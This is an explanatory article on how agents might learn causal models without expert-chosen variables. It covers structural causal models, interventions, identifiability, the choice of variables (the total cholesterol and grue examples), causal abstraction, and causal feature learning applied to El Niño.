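# How agents can learn abstract causal models without expert-defined variables or interventions

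## What does a causal model need that a human expert usually supplies?

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that predicts what would happen if someone changed part of it. An ordinary statistical model predicts some quantities from others, but its predictions hold only while nobody interferes with the system. For example, the number of storks in a European country is a fair guide to its birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate. Economists, doctors and biologists use causal models to work out how a minimum wage affects employment or how a drug affects the heart. In nearly all of this work, a person has decided beforehand which quantities the model contains and what it would mean to change one of them. A machine that learns from a camera and its own movements has nobody to make these decisions for it. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly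 studied whether such a machine could make them itself, and what experience it would need.

### The parts of a causal model

A causal variable is a quantity that the model treats as one unit, such as a dose, a temperature or the position of a cup. It can act as a cause or an effect, and someone can intervene on it. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects; the direct causes of a variable are its parents. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that fixes its value, or the probabilities of its values, from its parents. Put the variables and mechanisms together, add noise for whatever the model leaves out, and the result is a structural causal model (SCM). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write each mechanism as an assignment:

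X := f(parents of X, U)

Here U is the noise. The sign := shows the direction of causation, which an ordinary equals sign does not. For example, rain wets the ground, but wetting the ground with a hose does not cause rain. A causal Bayesian network is closely related to an SCM, but it combines f and U into a single probability of X given its parents.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for the simplest kind, which replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x. On the graph, this erases every arrow into X. For instance, if a biologist knocks out a gene, its activity no longer depends on the genes that regulated it.

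A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, for example by setting it to a constant or by tossing a coin to decide who gets a drug. A soft intervention changes the variable's mechanism but may leave it dependent on those causes, as when a campaign persuades doctors to prescribe a drug more often, though still mainly to their sicker patients. A single-node intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one variable, and a multi-node intervention changes several at once.

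A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them rise and fall together even when neither affects the other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait of an organism. One gene causes the trait, so knocking it out weakens the trait. The other only shares a cause with the trait, so knocking it out has no effect on it. Both genes predict the trait equally well, and plotting either against the trait would not show which one causes it.

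### Why more watching does not help

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with two variables, A and B, that follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. At least three causal models produce exactly this distribution.

| | A causes B | B causes A | A hidden C causes both |
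|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | A has variance 1; B := A + noise of variance 1 | B has variance 2; A := B/2 + noise of variance 1/2 | C has variance 1; A := 0.8C + noise of variance 0.36; B := 1.25C + noise of variance 0.4375 |
| A after do(B = 5) | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| B after do(A = 1) | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 2 |

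Means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so passive observation cannot distinguish the three models. More readings would estimate the covariance more precisely but would not determine any of the arrows. Experiments can distinguish the models. If setting B to 5 shifts the mean of A to 2.5, then B causes A. If the mean of A does not change, B does not cause A, and setting A to 1 decides between the remaining two models.

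Observing B and setting B can also give different forecasts of A. In all three models, A averages 2.5 among the cases where B happens to equal 5. That average is the right forecast for A after *setting* B to 5 only if B causes A.

The missing property is called identifiability. A feature of a model is identifiable if it is the same in every candidate model that fits the same unlimited data, up to harmless differences such as the order or scale of the variables. The direction of the arrow is not identifiable here. That result depends on which candidates one admits, though, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews several assumptions under which directions can be identified from passive data. For example, if the relation is linear and the noise is not Gaussian, predicting the effect from the cause with the best linear fit leaves an error that is independent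 of the cause. Predicting in the wrong direction leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the supposed cause but still depends on it. Certain nonlinear relations distinguish the two directions in a similar way.

Assuming that all the noise terms have the same variance also identifies the causal direction. In the example, this assumption selects "A causes B", where the noise variances are 1 and 1, over "B causes A", where they are 2 and 1/2. But recording B in units twice as large halves every reading. The variances then become 1 and 1/4 if A causes B, and 1/2 and 1/2 if B causes A, so the same assumption selects "B causes A". Somebody therefore has to know which units are right, and Ni accordingly treats rescaling variables as a modelling choice rather than harmless data preparation.

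Lange and Kording (2025) conclude in *Causality in the human niche* that machine learning cannot answer causal questions from observational records alone. It also needs either a knowledgeable person who can rule out some models or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. For example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but no number of such records will show whether struggling students should work less.

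### What the expert brings

The example began with A and B already given. In practice, someone has done a good deal of work by then, most of it mental. The table below lists what the designer of a heart drug trial supplies and what a robot has instead.

| Input | In the drug trial | For a robot with a camera and motors |
|---|---|---|
| The variables | Dose, cholesterol, heart attack | Pixel values and motor commands |
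| Their level of detail | Total cholesterol, or its LDL and HDL parts separately | No reason to prefer a block to one of its corners, or to the whole pile |
| The measurements | A blood test in week 12, under a fixed protocol | Frames in which one pixel shows a block now and bare table a second later |
| The permitted arrows | A heart attack in week 10 cannot affect the dose in week 1 | Order in time, but no list of things for the arrows to join |
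| The available interventions | Drug or placebo, by lot | Turning a joint by some angle |
| The judgement that an intervention went as intended | Patients took the pills and kept their other medicines as they were | No protocol to check a movement against |

A causal model's level of detail can change the answer it gives. An economist who studies the minimum wage has to decide whether "employment" means jobs or hours worked, because an employer may cut one and not the other. Even specialists in causal abstraction, the study of when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one, mostly rely on a person to choose the level of detail. According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026), an expert usually proposes the simple model and then tests whether the detailed system implements it.

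Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out the research programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. They observed that most work on causality starts from variables that somebody has already provided, and that the decision about what to measure brings in a great deal of prior knowledge. A learning algorithm given a spreadsheet with the columns "dose" and "cholesterol" already has a good part of the answer, because somebody has chosen the variables.

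A robot is not given the variables that a human expert would usually define. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a robotic finger that moves and makes a cube fall. This changes very little if the scene is described by the positions of the finger and cube, but a great deal if it is described by pixels. A change in the lighting or camera angle may alter every pixel. One could draw a causal graph over the pixels, but its mechanisms would not stay the same from one scene to the next, and that stability is what makes a causal model useful.

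The last input in the table is the easiest to overlook. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate it with a dialogue about the same A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. After Omar's first action, B has a variance of 7, so she asks him to try again. After his second, B is 5 but A is always 1, and she objects that he has intervened on A as well. After his third, the numbers match her prediction, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

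Sofia accepted an attempt as the intended intervention only once its result matched her view, even though each objection sounds reasonable. In a hospital, protocols and shared habits do much to settle, before any results arrive, what counts as giving the drug. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such a consensus exists for variables an algorithm has extracted from pixels. They also doubt that it would carry over to a laboratory where a language model proposes the experiments, a human scientist runs them, and the model judges the outcome.

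### Three tasks that share a name

People use "causal learning" for three different jobs, which differ in how much of the expert's work is already done.

The least demanding task is to estimate an effect when the graph is known. Suppose half of all patients are mild cases and half severe, and doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, the figures are 50% and 40%. Overall, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients, so the drug looks harmful. But severity is a confounder, because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group, then averaging over the whole population, gives recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, which shows that the drug helps.

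That correction is right only if severity affects treatment. If the drug instead made cases severe, the records would be the same, but the pooled figures would be correct and the drug would be harmful. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a real example of each kind. In a comparison of kidney stone treatments, stone size is a confounder, so the analyst has to adjust for it. In a comparison of Covid-19 death rates between countries, age lies on the causal path from country to death, so an analyst who wants the total effect of country should not adjust for it.

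Causal discovery is the harder task of learning the graph over variables that somebody has already supplied. If no arrows may form a loop, there are 25 possible graphs for three variables and more than four quintillion for ten. Patterns of independence in the data rule out many of them, but seldom leave only one. Ni's running example is a chain, X → Y → W, with Gaussian noise. Two other graphs fit the same passive data, the reversed chain and a fork in which Y causes both X and W, and X has no effect on W in either of them. Randomising Y distinguishes the three graphs, because only W responds in the original chain, only X responds in the reversed one, and both respond in the fork.

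Causal representation learning (CRL) starts without the variables as well. It usually assumes that a few latent variables, which nobody measures directly, obey a causal model, and that an unknown mixing function turns them into raw observations. For a camera, the latent variables might be the positions of objects, and the mixing function would be the process that turns those positions into an image. The learner receives only the images and has to recover the variables, the graph and the mechanisms. Current work, including *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), applies the same definition to text and time series. Passive data are even less useful here than in causal discovery. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that the task is impossible with observational data alone, so the learner needs another source of information.

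An obvious source is the learner's own behaviour. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use "agent" to mean a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and would act differently if it knew its actions' consequences had changed. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A skill, or option, is a policy that runs until a stopping point. One example is closing a gripper round a cup and lifting until the cup is clear of the table.

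Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, argued that existing causal frameworks don't tell an agent which variables to choose or which of its policies should count as interventions. The agent would therefore have to learn a set of skills for intervening along with its variables. Treating every motor command as an intervention doesn't solve the problem, because turning a joint by two degrees does not set any variable that one would want in a model. Putting a cup on the left-hand shelf might set one, but a robot would first have to learn how to do it, and also that cups and shelves exist.

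## What makes one choice of variables better than another?

Philosophers of science have studied how to choose causal variables for more than twenty years, mostly with examples from medicine and physics. They found early on that a badly chosen variable can spoil even a perfectly run experiment.

### The trouble with total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, but doctors at first measured only their sum, total cholesterol. Suppose that heart risk, in arbitrary units, equals 2 × LDL − HDL. When total cholesterol rises by 10, risk rises by 20 if the increase is all LDL, falls by 10 if it is all HDL, and stays the same if it is one third LDL and two thirds HDL. So raising total cholesterol by 10 has no definite effect on risk.

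Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention of this kind ambiguous. In their invented population, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and a person with one high and one low has a "medium" total cholesterol. Such people have an 80% chance of heart disease if LDL is the high one, and a 10% chance if HDL is. If a randomised trial tests a drug that brings everyone to a medium total by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the measured rate of heart disease will be 10%. Researchers could not tell from this result that another drug could produce the same total but a rate of 80%. Randomisation does not remove this ambiguity, because the ambiguity does not come from confounding.

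A sum can also have a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that heart disease depends only on the total, with a risk of 10% at low, 30% at medium and 80% at high. The risk at a medium total is then 30% however that total is reached. But the same total still has no definite effect on a second disease that HDL alone causes, so whether a variable is a suitable cause depends on the effect being studied. Formal tests of simplified models build on the condition that every way of producing a variable's value has the same effect.

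In a similar argument about obesity, some epidemiologists hold that its effect on mortality is undefined, because losing weight through diet and through exercise have different consequences. Pearl disagrees, arguing in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical, minimal change that brings obesity to x, whatever means people use in practice. That answer works if there is a single minimal change. But total cholesterol can be raised by 10 units in at least two equally small ways, by adding 10 units of LDL or 10 units of HDL.

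*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) distinguishes two reasons why studies of the same variable may disagree. The first is that an intervention may have side effects. Exercise, for example, might affect the heart directly as well as through weight. An analyst may be able to correct for the direct effect and keep weight as the variable. The second is that the variable may combine parts with different effects, as total cholesterol does. Even an ideal intervention on such a variable is ambiguous, so the analyst has to split the variable or accept the ambiguity.

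### One system, two vocabularies

The choice of variables can change the causal graph even when nothing is hidden or lumped together. The variables A and B from earlier have variances 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. Let A be the height of a platform and B the height of a cup that stands on a pile of books on the platform, both measured from their averages. Raising the platform raises the cup, so A causes B. But one could equally describe the scene by A and B − A, the cup's height above the platform. The covariance of these two is 1 − 1 = 0, and because the distribution is Gaussian, they are independent. The graph for this pair therefore has no arrow, even though both pairs contain the same information, since adding A to B − A gives back B.

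Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, links this kind of problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The word seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but somebody who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Eberhardt shows that linear causal models in general allow such translations, so two different sets of variables can describe the same system equally well.

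The result extends an example from Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Two particles have independent positions, P and Q, and neither affects the other. The same positions can be described by C = 2P + Q and D = P + 2Q, which have a correlation of 0.8 although neither causes the other. C and D have no common cause either, because they restate P and Q and are not effects of them. A learner that started with C and D and assumed every correlation has a causal explanation would search for an arrow or a confounder that does not exist.

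The graph that a causal discovery algorithm finds therefore depends on the variables someone gives it. More data about the cup would confirm both that A correlates with B and that A does not correlate with B − A, so whether the scene contains an arrow depends on the choice of variables.

One way to break the tie is to prefer the description with the fewest arrows. This favours the pair (A, B − A) over (A, B), because A and B − A are independent and need no arrow between them. But B and 2A − B are also independent (their covariance is 2 − 2 = 0), so the pair (B, 2A − B) does equally well. If the heights were not Gaussian, B and 2A − B would be uncorrelated but still dependent, which would rule that pair out. Because the heights are Gaussian, the learner has to see something change to choose between the two remaining pairs.

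| Variables | Passive data | Someone raises the platform by 3 | A gripper holds the cup at a fixed height above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Correlated | A's mechanism changes; B follows by its old one | B no longer depends on A |
| A and B − A | Independent | Only A changes | B − A now depends on A |
| B and 2A − B | Independent | Both shift by 3 | Both change |

If good variables have mechanisms that can change one at a time, raising the platform counts against the third pair, because it disturbs both mechanisms at once. It does not decide between the first two pairs, and neither does the gripper, which changes one mechanism in each. Which of these two pairs gives the simpler description depends on what the robot can do. Using the gripper cuts B off from its usual cause in one pair but creates a new dependence in the other. The opposite is true for a robot that can only slip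 books under the cup, since adding books until the pile reaches a set height fixes B − A and leaves B dependent on A.

Spirtes considers whether location could determine which variables are the real ones. With the particles at P = 2 and Q = 3, C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4 at the same time. Because this takes coordinated action in two places, P and Q seem to be the real variables. But the argument works only for things that occupy separate places, unlike a country's GDP and inflation rate or a person's intelligence and personality. Spirtes adds that one drug might well change LDL alone, while another might change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL.

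### Criteria that pull in different directions

James Woodward, a philosopher who analyses causes in terms of interventions, has proposed criteria for choosing variables. As McDonald explains in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, he divides them into two groups. Some apply to a single variable, whose values must, for instance, exclude one another, so "red" and "scarlet" cannot both be values of one colour variable. Others concern how variables relate. A causal relation should be stable, meaning that it survives changes in background conditions, and proportional, meaning that changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect.

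The standard example of proportionality is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" is proportional to the pecking, because every change in it changes whether the pigeon pecks. A variable that lists every shade isn't proportional, because some changes, such as from taupe to cyan, make no difference to the pecking. Proportionality seems to explain why a coarse variable can be better than a detailed one.

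Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, disputes this. A variable whose only values are "cyan" and "scarlet" also correlates perfectly with pecking, and nobody would call it the right one. McDonald replies that a variable must cover all the possibilities, and this one leaves out other colors, such as beige. In a factory that makes only cyan and scarlet chips, it would be a good variable. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing which colors are possible, and a learner that has seen only cyan and scarlet chips has no evidence that other colors are.

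The criteria also conflict. Avoiding ambiguity favours finer variables, such as LDL and HDL instead of their sum. But Dong points out that coarse variables are easier to measure, simplify the model and cover more cases. As a compromise, Dong sometimes restricts where a variable applies instead of splitting it. For example, two habitats can have the same biodiversity but differ in how their species interact, so adding species might stabilise one and not the other. Biodiversity may still be usable as a cause of stability among habitats whose species interact in similar ways.

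An agent that only minimized the number of arrows would merge the whole scene into one variable, which would be useless. Even a weaker preference for few arrows can conflict with the agent's goals. A and B − A make the sparser graph, but a robot that has to bring the cup level with a shelf needs to know B. It can compute B from A and B − A, but that puts B back in the model. Dong treats variable choice as a pragmatic question of whether to use a variable as a cause in a particular kind of study, and there may be no answer that holds for every study.

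### Is "good enough" good enough?

If the right variables depend on the task, perhaps an agent should stop looking for the true ones. Lange and Kording argue for this based on how people think. A physicist could explain a broken vase by describing cracks spreading through a network of molecules, but most people would say the cat knocked it off the shelf. People build rough models like this as they need them, at whatever level of detail the situation requires, and use them to decide what to do.

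Lange and Kording argue that SCMs capture this poorly. People who know about cups can predict a lot about bowls because the two have similar properties, but an SCM has no natural way to express the analogy. People also build new models on the spot when they meet something unfamiliar. Much of what they know is not causal. Lange and Kording suggest that the link between "bicycle" and "has wheels" is one example, which may be why machine-learning researchers disagree about whether an image's category causes the image or the other way round. They conclude that for settings as complex as everyday life, research should focus less on guaranteeing identifiability and more on models that are simple, learnable and good enough for the task.

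A model can be good enough by luck. For example, an agent whose only cholesterol drug raises HDL learns that raising total cholesterol by 10 lowers risk by 10, and every test it runs confirms this. Then it gets a second drug, which raises LDL. The agent predicts that risk will fall by 10, but the drug raises it by 20. The earlier tests could not distinguish the agent's model from a correct one. The problem is worse if the agent can decide afterwards which of its actions counted as interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under one such circular interpretation, every model that fits the passive data passes every experiment.

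Lange and Kording's own description of the world strengthens this objection. They stress that the environment is open-ended and constantly presents new situations, so an agent should expect to encounter the second drug eventually. But the agent may need fairly little from identifiability theory. If it knows which of its predictions the evidence supports, it can do without a guarantee that it has found the one true set of variables.

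Spirtes and Scheines consider passive records of total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. They ask whether each of the four affects each of the others, which makes twelve questions. A standard method that assumes unambiguous interventions answers six of them and returns "can't tell" for the rest. Two of its answers are that changing total cholesterol affects neither of the other diseases. At least one of these must be wrong, since nobody can change the total without changing HDL or LDL. A method that allows for ambiguity answers only two of the twelve. But in the version where heart disease depends on the total alone, this method still recovers the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. The agent gets fewer answers this way but learns where its model might fail.

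### Noticing that a variable is missing

An agent has reason to suspect that its variables are wrong if it performs what it takes to be the same intervention twice and gets different results. Dong imagines a similar case, in which researchers in the 1950s do not know that cholesterol has parts, and their studies of it keep disagreeing. One plausible explanation would be that total cholesterol is a mixture.

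Passive data can also contain clues that a variable is poorly chosen. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider total cholesterol, the sum of HDL and LDL, alongside two diseases, one caused by each. The diseases are independent of each other, but both correlate with the total, so a standard discovery method wrongly infers that the diseases cause the cholesterol. Most variables have some random variation of their own, but all the variation in total cholesterol comes from HDL or LDL, and so also shows up in one of the diseases. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, can detect this if the sources are not Gaussian. The check needs a measured effect of each hidden part, because if only one disease were recorded, the other part of the cholesterol would look like ordinary noise.

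Such clues show that a variable is faulty but don't supply a better one. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, built an agent that gets the missing concept from someone else. In their example, a barley farmer knows about grain varieties, fertiliser, soil and rain. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer has never heard of either and would be unlikely to discover them by planting more barley.

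The agent has to add the new variable and the new action to its model, then work out how they connect to the rest of it. It cannot check past harvests for fungus, but it can infer that it never applied fungicide, because the set-up rules out doing so by accident. To keep the revision manageable, the agent adds no more complexity than the evidence requires and changes the set of possibilities it already considers as little as possible. It must also allow for anything that has happened, however rare. In simulations on randomly generated decision problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of variables critical to success. A comparison agent that could ignore observed possibilities did worse.

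The expert in these simulations knows the true problem completely and always gives sincere, relevant advice. Innes and colleagues also assume that the agent's first list of variables is incomplete but never wrong, so the agent only adds variables. An agent that started with total cholesterol where the true model has LDL and HDL would break that assumption.

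## When is a simplified causal model true to the detailed system?

A litre of gas contains about 10^22 molecules, but an engineer can predict how it will respond to heating using only its temperature and pressure. Total cholesterol also reduces a detailed state to a single number, but its effects are ambiguous. Research on causal abstraction aims to define exactly how these two cases differ. An agent that builds variables from pixels needs this distinction because it has to treat enormous numbers of different images as the same, and some of those groupings will be mistakes.

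### Two routes to one prediction

A system has two lamps and a bell, and 01 means that the first lamp is off and the second is on. The bell rings with probability 0.1 when the lamps are at 00, 0.5 at 01 or 10, and 0.9 at 11. A simpler model replaces the two lamps with one variable N, the number of lamps lit. In that model, the bell rings with probability 0.1 when N is 0, 0.5 when N is 1, and 0.9 when N is 2.

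Two maps connect the models. The state map, usually written τ, turns each detailed state into a simple one, so 01 and 10 both become N = 1. The intervention map, written ω, does the same for interventions, so setting the lamps to 01 becomes do(N = 1).

To find the effect of setting the lamps to 01, we can work out the result in the detailed model and then count the lit lamps, or we can translate the intervention first and use only the simple model. Both methods give one lit lamp and a bell that rings with probability 0.5. They also agree for the other three settings, so N is a sound variable.

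Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made this agreement into a definition. The simple model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(P after i) = Q after ω(i)

Here P and Q are the joint distributions over all the variables of the detailed model and the simple model, and τ(P) is the distribution that results from simplifying each state drawn from P. "No intervention" counts as a permitted intervention, so the models must also match on passive data.

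The definition places two requirements on ω. Every intervention in the simple model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that do(N = 1) always describes something a person could do. The map ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one detailed intervention extends another, as when someone sets the second lamp as well as the first, their simple counterparts must be related in the same way.

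Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of why the order requirement is needed. Suppose X2 always equals −X1 unless someone intervenes, and the simple model keeps only the sum of the two. The sum is always 0 without an intervention, and it equals X1 after do(X2 = 0). Without the order requirement, the simple model could match both distributions by pairing the untouched system with do(sum = 0), and the intervention on X2 with no intervention in the simple model. It would then represent an untouched system as one that had been intervened on.

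Some familiar simplifications pass the test, such as dropping variables that nobody intervenes on. Averaging also passes in a linear system if every cause has the same total effect, a condition that LDL and HDL don't meet. For example, if one unit of W1 adds 2 to Z1 and 1 to Z2, while one unit of W2 adds nothing to Z1 and 3 to Z2, then each cause adds 3 in total. Raising the average of W1 and W2 by 1 therefore raises the average of Z1 and Z2 by 3, however the increase is split between W1 and W2.

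### Loopholes in the definition

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformations are far too easy to find. For example, a model of lamps and a model of tides can be exact transformations of each other if neither model allows interventions and each has a background state that is certain to occur. Each model then has only one outcome, and every state of one model can be mapped to the single outcome of the other. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring the transformation to be exact for every distribution over the background conditions.

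A freely chosen intervention map can also make models with different causal structures match exactly. In model A, the second lamp copies the first, and people can set only the first. In model B, the lamps are unconnected, and people can only set both to the same value. Pairing "turn on the first lamp" in A with "turn on both" in B makes the two models agree on everything, although A has an arrow between the lamps and B has none. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives similar cases, including a simple model that has lost the causal link between two variables and still qualifies as an exact transformation.

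Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ. A detailed intervention counts as do(N = 1) only if the states it leaves open correspond exactly to the states that do(N = 1) leaves open. Setting the lamps to 01 qualifies, since only the bell remains undecided. Turning on the first lamp without setting the second does not count as any intervention on N, because N could then be 1 or 2. They also require τ to reach every state of the simple model, so that the simple model has no states without a counterpart in the detailed system. They call the result a τ-abstraction.

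When the state map is fixed in advance, nobody can decide afterwards, as Sofia did, which action counted as which intervention. Cohen states a version of the two-route condition for an agent's own actions, but the agent still has to choose the state map.

Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive* abstraction to be the most useful version. It requires that each simple variable summarise its own separate group of detailed variables, and that every intervention on the simple variables be possible. Features of an image can easily fail these requirements. In a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, let one variable count the black pixels in the upper half and another count those in the left half. Both counts are well defined, but they can't be set independently because the halves share 2,500 pixels. If all 5,000 upper pixels are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black ones.

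Researchers have since proposed more definitions. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) compares several, and *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) allows the state map to involve chance. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Lorenz and Tull find no consensus on which definition suits which situation, and they unify many of the definitions using category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine.

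In Lorenz and Tull's account, a model assigns probabilities to diagrams, and a question such as "how does the bell respond to N?" is also a diagram. An abstraction is a *natural transformation*, which here means a family of state maps that give the same result whether applied before or after answering the question. This generalizes the lamp condition and also covers models that are not causal, such as quantum circuits. Lorenz and Tull add a stricter kind of abstraction in which each mechanism of the simple model, not just its overall predictions, matches a specific part of the detailed one. They leave open how often real cases meet this stricter standard.

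### When the routes almost agree

Suppose the bell instead rings with probability 0.4 at 01 and 0.6 at 10. The simple model can make only one prediction p when N = 1, so it must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. Setting p = 0.5 keeps the error to 0.1 in both. N is no longer an exact summary, but it would be accurate enough for many purposes.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) made this precise in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. They choose a measure of distance between states of the simple model and find the intervention for which the two routes end furthest apart. If that distance is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction. With p = 0.5, N gives a 0.1-approximate abstraction of the lamps. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) likewise defines abstraction error as the largest distance between the routes.

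Worst-case error can be too strict a measure. Someone who sets a thermostat to 70°F does not worry that it might superheat one corner of the room and freeze the rest, even though the average would be right. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an error that averages over how people actually carry out an intervention. Suppose an agent told to light one lamp produces 01 nine times out of ten. Predicting p = 0.4 then gives an average error of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, compared with 0.1 for p = 0.5. But the worst-case error of p = 0.4 is 0.2, twice that of p = 0.5. The low average depends on the agent's habits as much as on the lamps, so the average error would rise if the agent began to favor the other lamp.

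The simple model may become exact again if people can perform fewer interventions. Suppose a master switch can force both lamps on or both off, and the lamps otherwise come on by themselves. Nobody can then perform do(N = 1). When one lamp happens to be lit, the bell's probability is a fixed mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, which the simple model can reproduce without error. If somebody installs separate switches, the model becomes wrong, just as the cholesterol model failed with the second drug after passing every earlier test. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples would also stop being exact if they permitted more interventions.

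One can also avoid the error by not merging any states. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) groups variables into clusters but defines an intervention on a cluster as setting every variable inside it. For the lamps, this keeps 01 and 10 distinct and removes the ambiguity. The graph is simpler, with one node for both lamps, but the agent still has to specify the state of each lamp. A simpler graph of this kind would be little help with a million pixels, because the agent would have to specify every pixel.

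### Finding the groups from data

All these definitions test a simple model that somebody already has, whereas causal feature learning constructs the variable itself. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) asked which feature of an image causes some behaviour in whoever or whatever sees it. In their test world, a horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour but still predicts it, because a hidden cause produces both.

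The numbers below are invented to fit that world. The behaviour has a base probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.4, and the hidden cause, which is present half the time, adds 0.3.

| The image contains | Probability of the behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter shows the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
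| A horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. From passive data, learn to predict the behaviour from the image, and group the images that give the same prediction. Here this produces four groups.
2. Pick one image from each group, show it repeatedly, and record how often the behaviour follows.
3. Give every image in a group the result of its representative, and merge the groups whose results are equal. Here two groups remain, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.
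4. Train a neural network on these labels so that it can classify new images.

There are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, but this procedure needs experiments on just four of them. Four are enough because, by the *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, every causal group consists of one or more whole predictive groups, except for a set of probability distributions of measure zero. Two images with different effects can share a prediction only if confounding cancels the difference exactly. For example, if the hidden cause added 0.4 instead of 0.3, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both predict the behaviour with probability 0.5. They would be in the same predictive group, although their effects would be 0.3 and 0.7. Even a slight change to any one of these numbers would make the two predictions differ.

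That guarantee is weaker in practice. With limited data, predictions of 0.50 and 0.51 look the same, so a near-tie is as harmful as an exact one. In a later paper, Chalupka and colleagues also concede that useful groups are themselves a measure-zero event if the definition is read strictly, since two images rarely have exactly the same effect. Using the method therefore already assumes that the system is special. The theorem also assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and does not influence it. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous quantities by sorting them into bins.

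Chalupka and colleagues tested whether the learned feature was the real cause by having a program alter images to switch the feature on or off. At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed. Over 20 rounds, the program showed altered images to the simulated agent and retrained on its responses, which reduced the failures to about 6%. Labeling the original images took only one experiment per group, but learning what to change in them took many more.

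The method also works when nobody has defined the effect. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the same three researchers simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. In half of the neurons, horizontal bars tended to set off a pulse and vertical bars tended to set off a rhythm. The other neurons often fell into a rhythm whatever the image. The algorithm grouped images by their effects and neural responses by their causes. It recovered four kinds of image and four kinds of response, and ignored the irrelevant rhythm, which ordinary clustering would have treated as important. But the researchers used their knowledge of the answer to make equal numbers of each kind of image, and they recommend doing the final merging of groups by hand.

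*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 13,140 pairs of wind and sea-surface temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. El Niño is an irregular warming of the eastern Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. The algorithm grouped wind maps by the temperatures they predicted, and temperature maps by how often they occurred with each kind of wind. The researchers asked for four groups of each and supplied no record of past El Niños.

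In one temperature group, about 75% of the maps showed temperatures more than 0.5°C above normal in the region climatologists use to define El Niño. In another, about 85% showed temperatures more than 0.5°C below normal there, the threshold for La Niña. The El Niño group occurred only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and then only about a quarter of the time. A standard clustering method, which grouped maps only by similarity, never identified the two phenomena more precisely, even with 16 groups.

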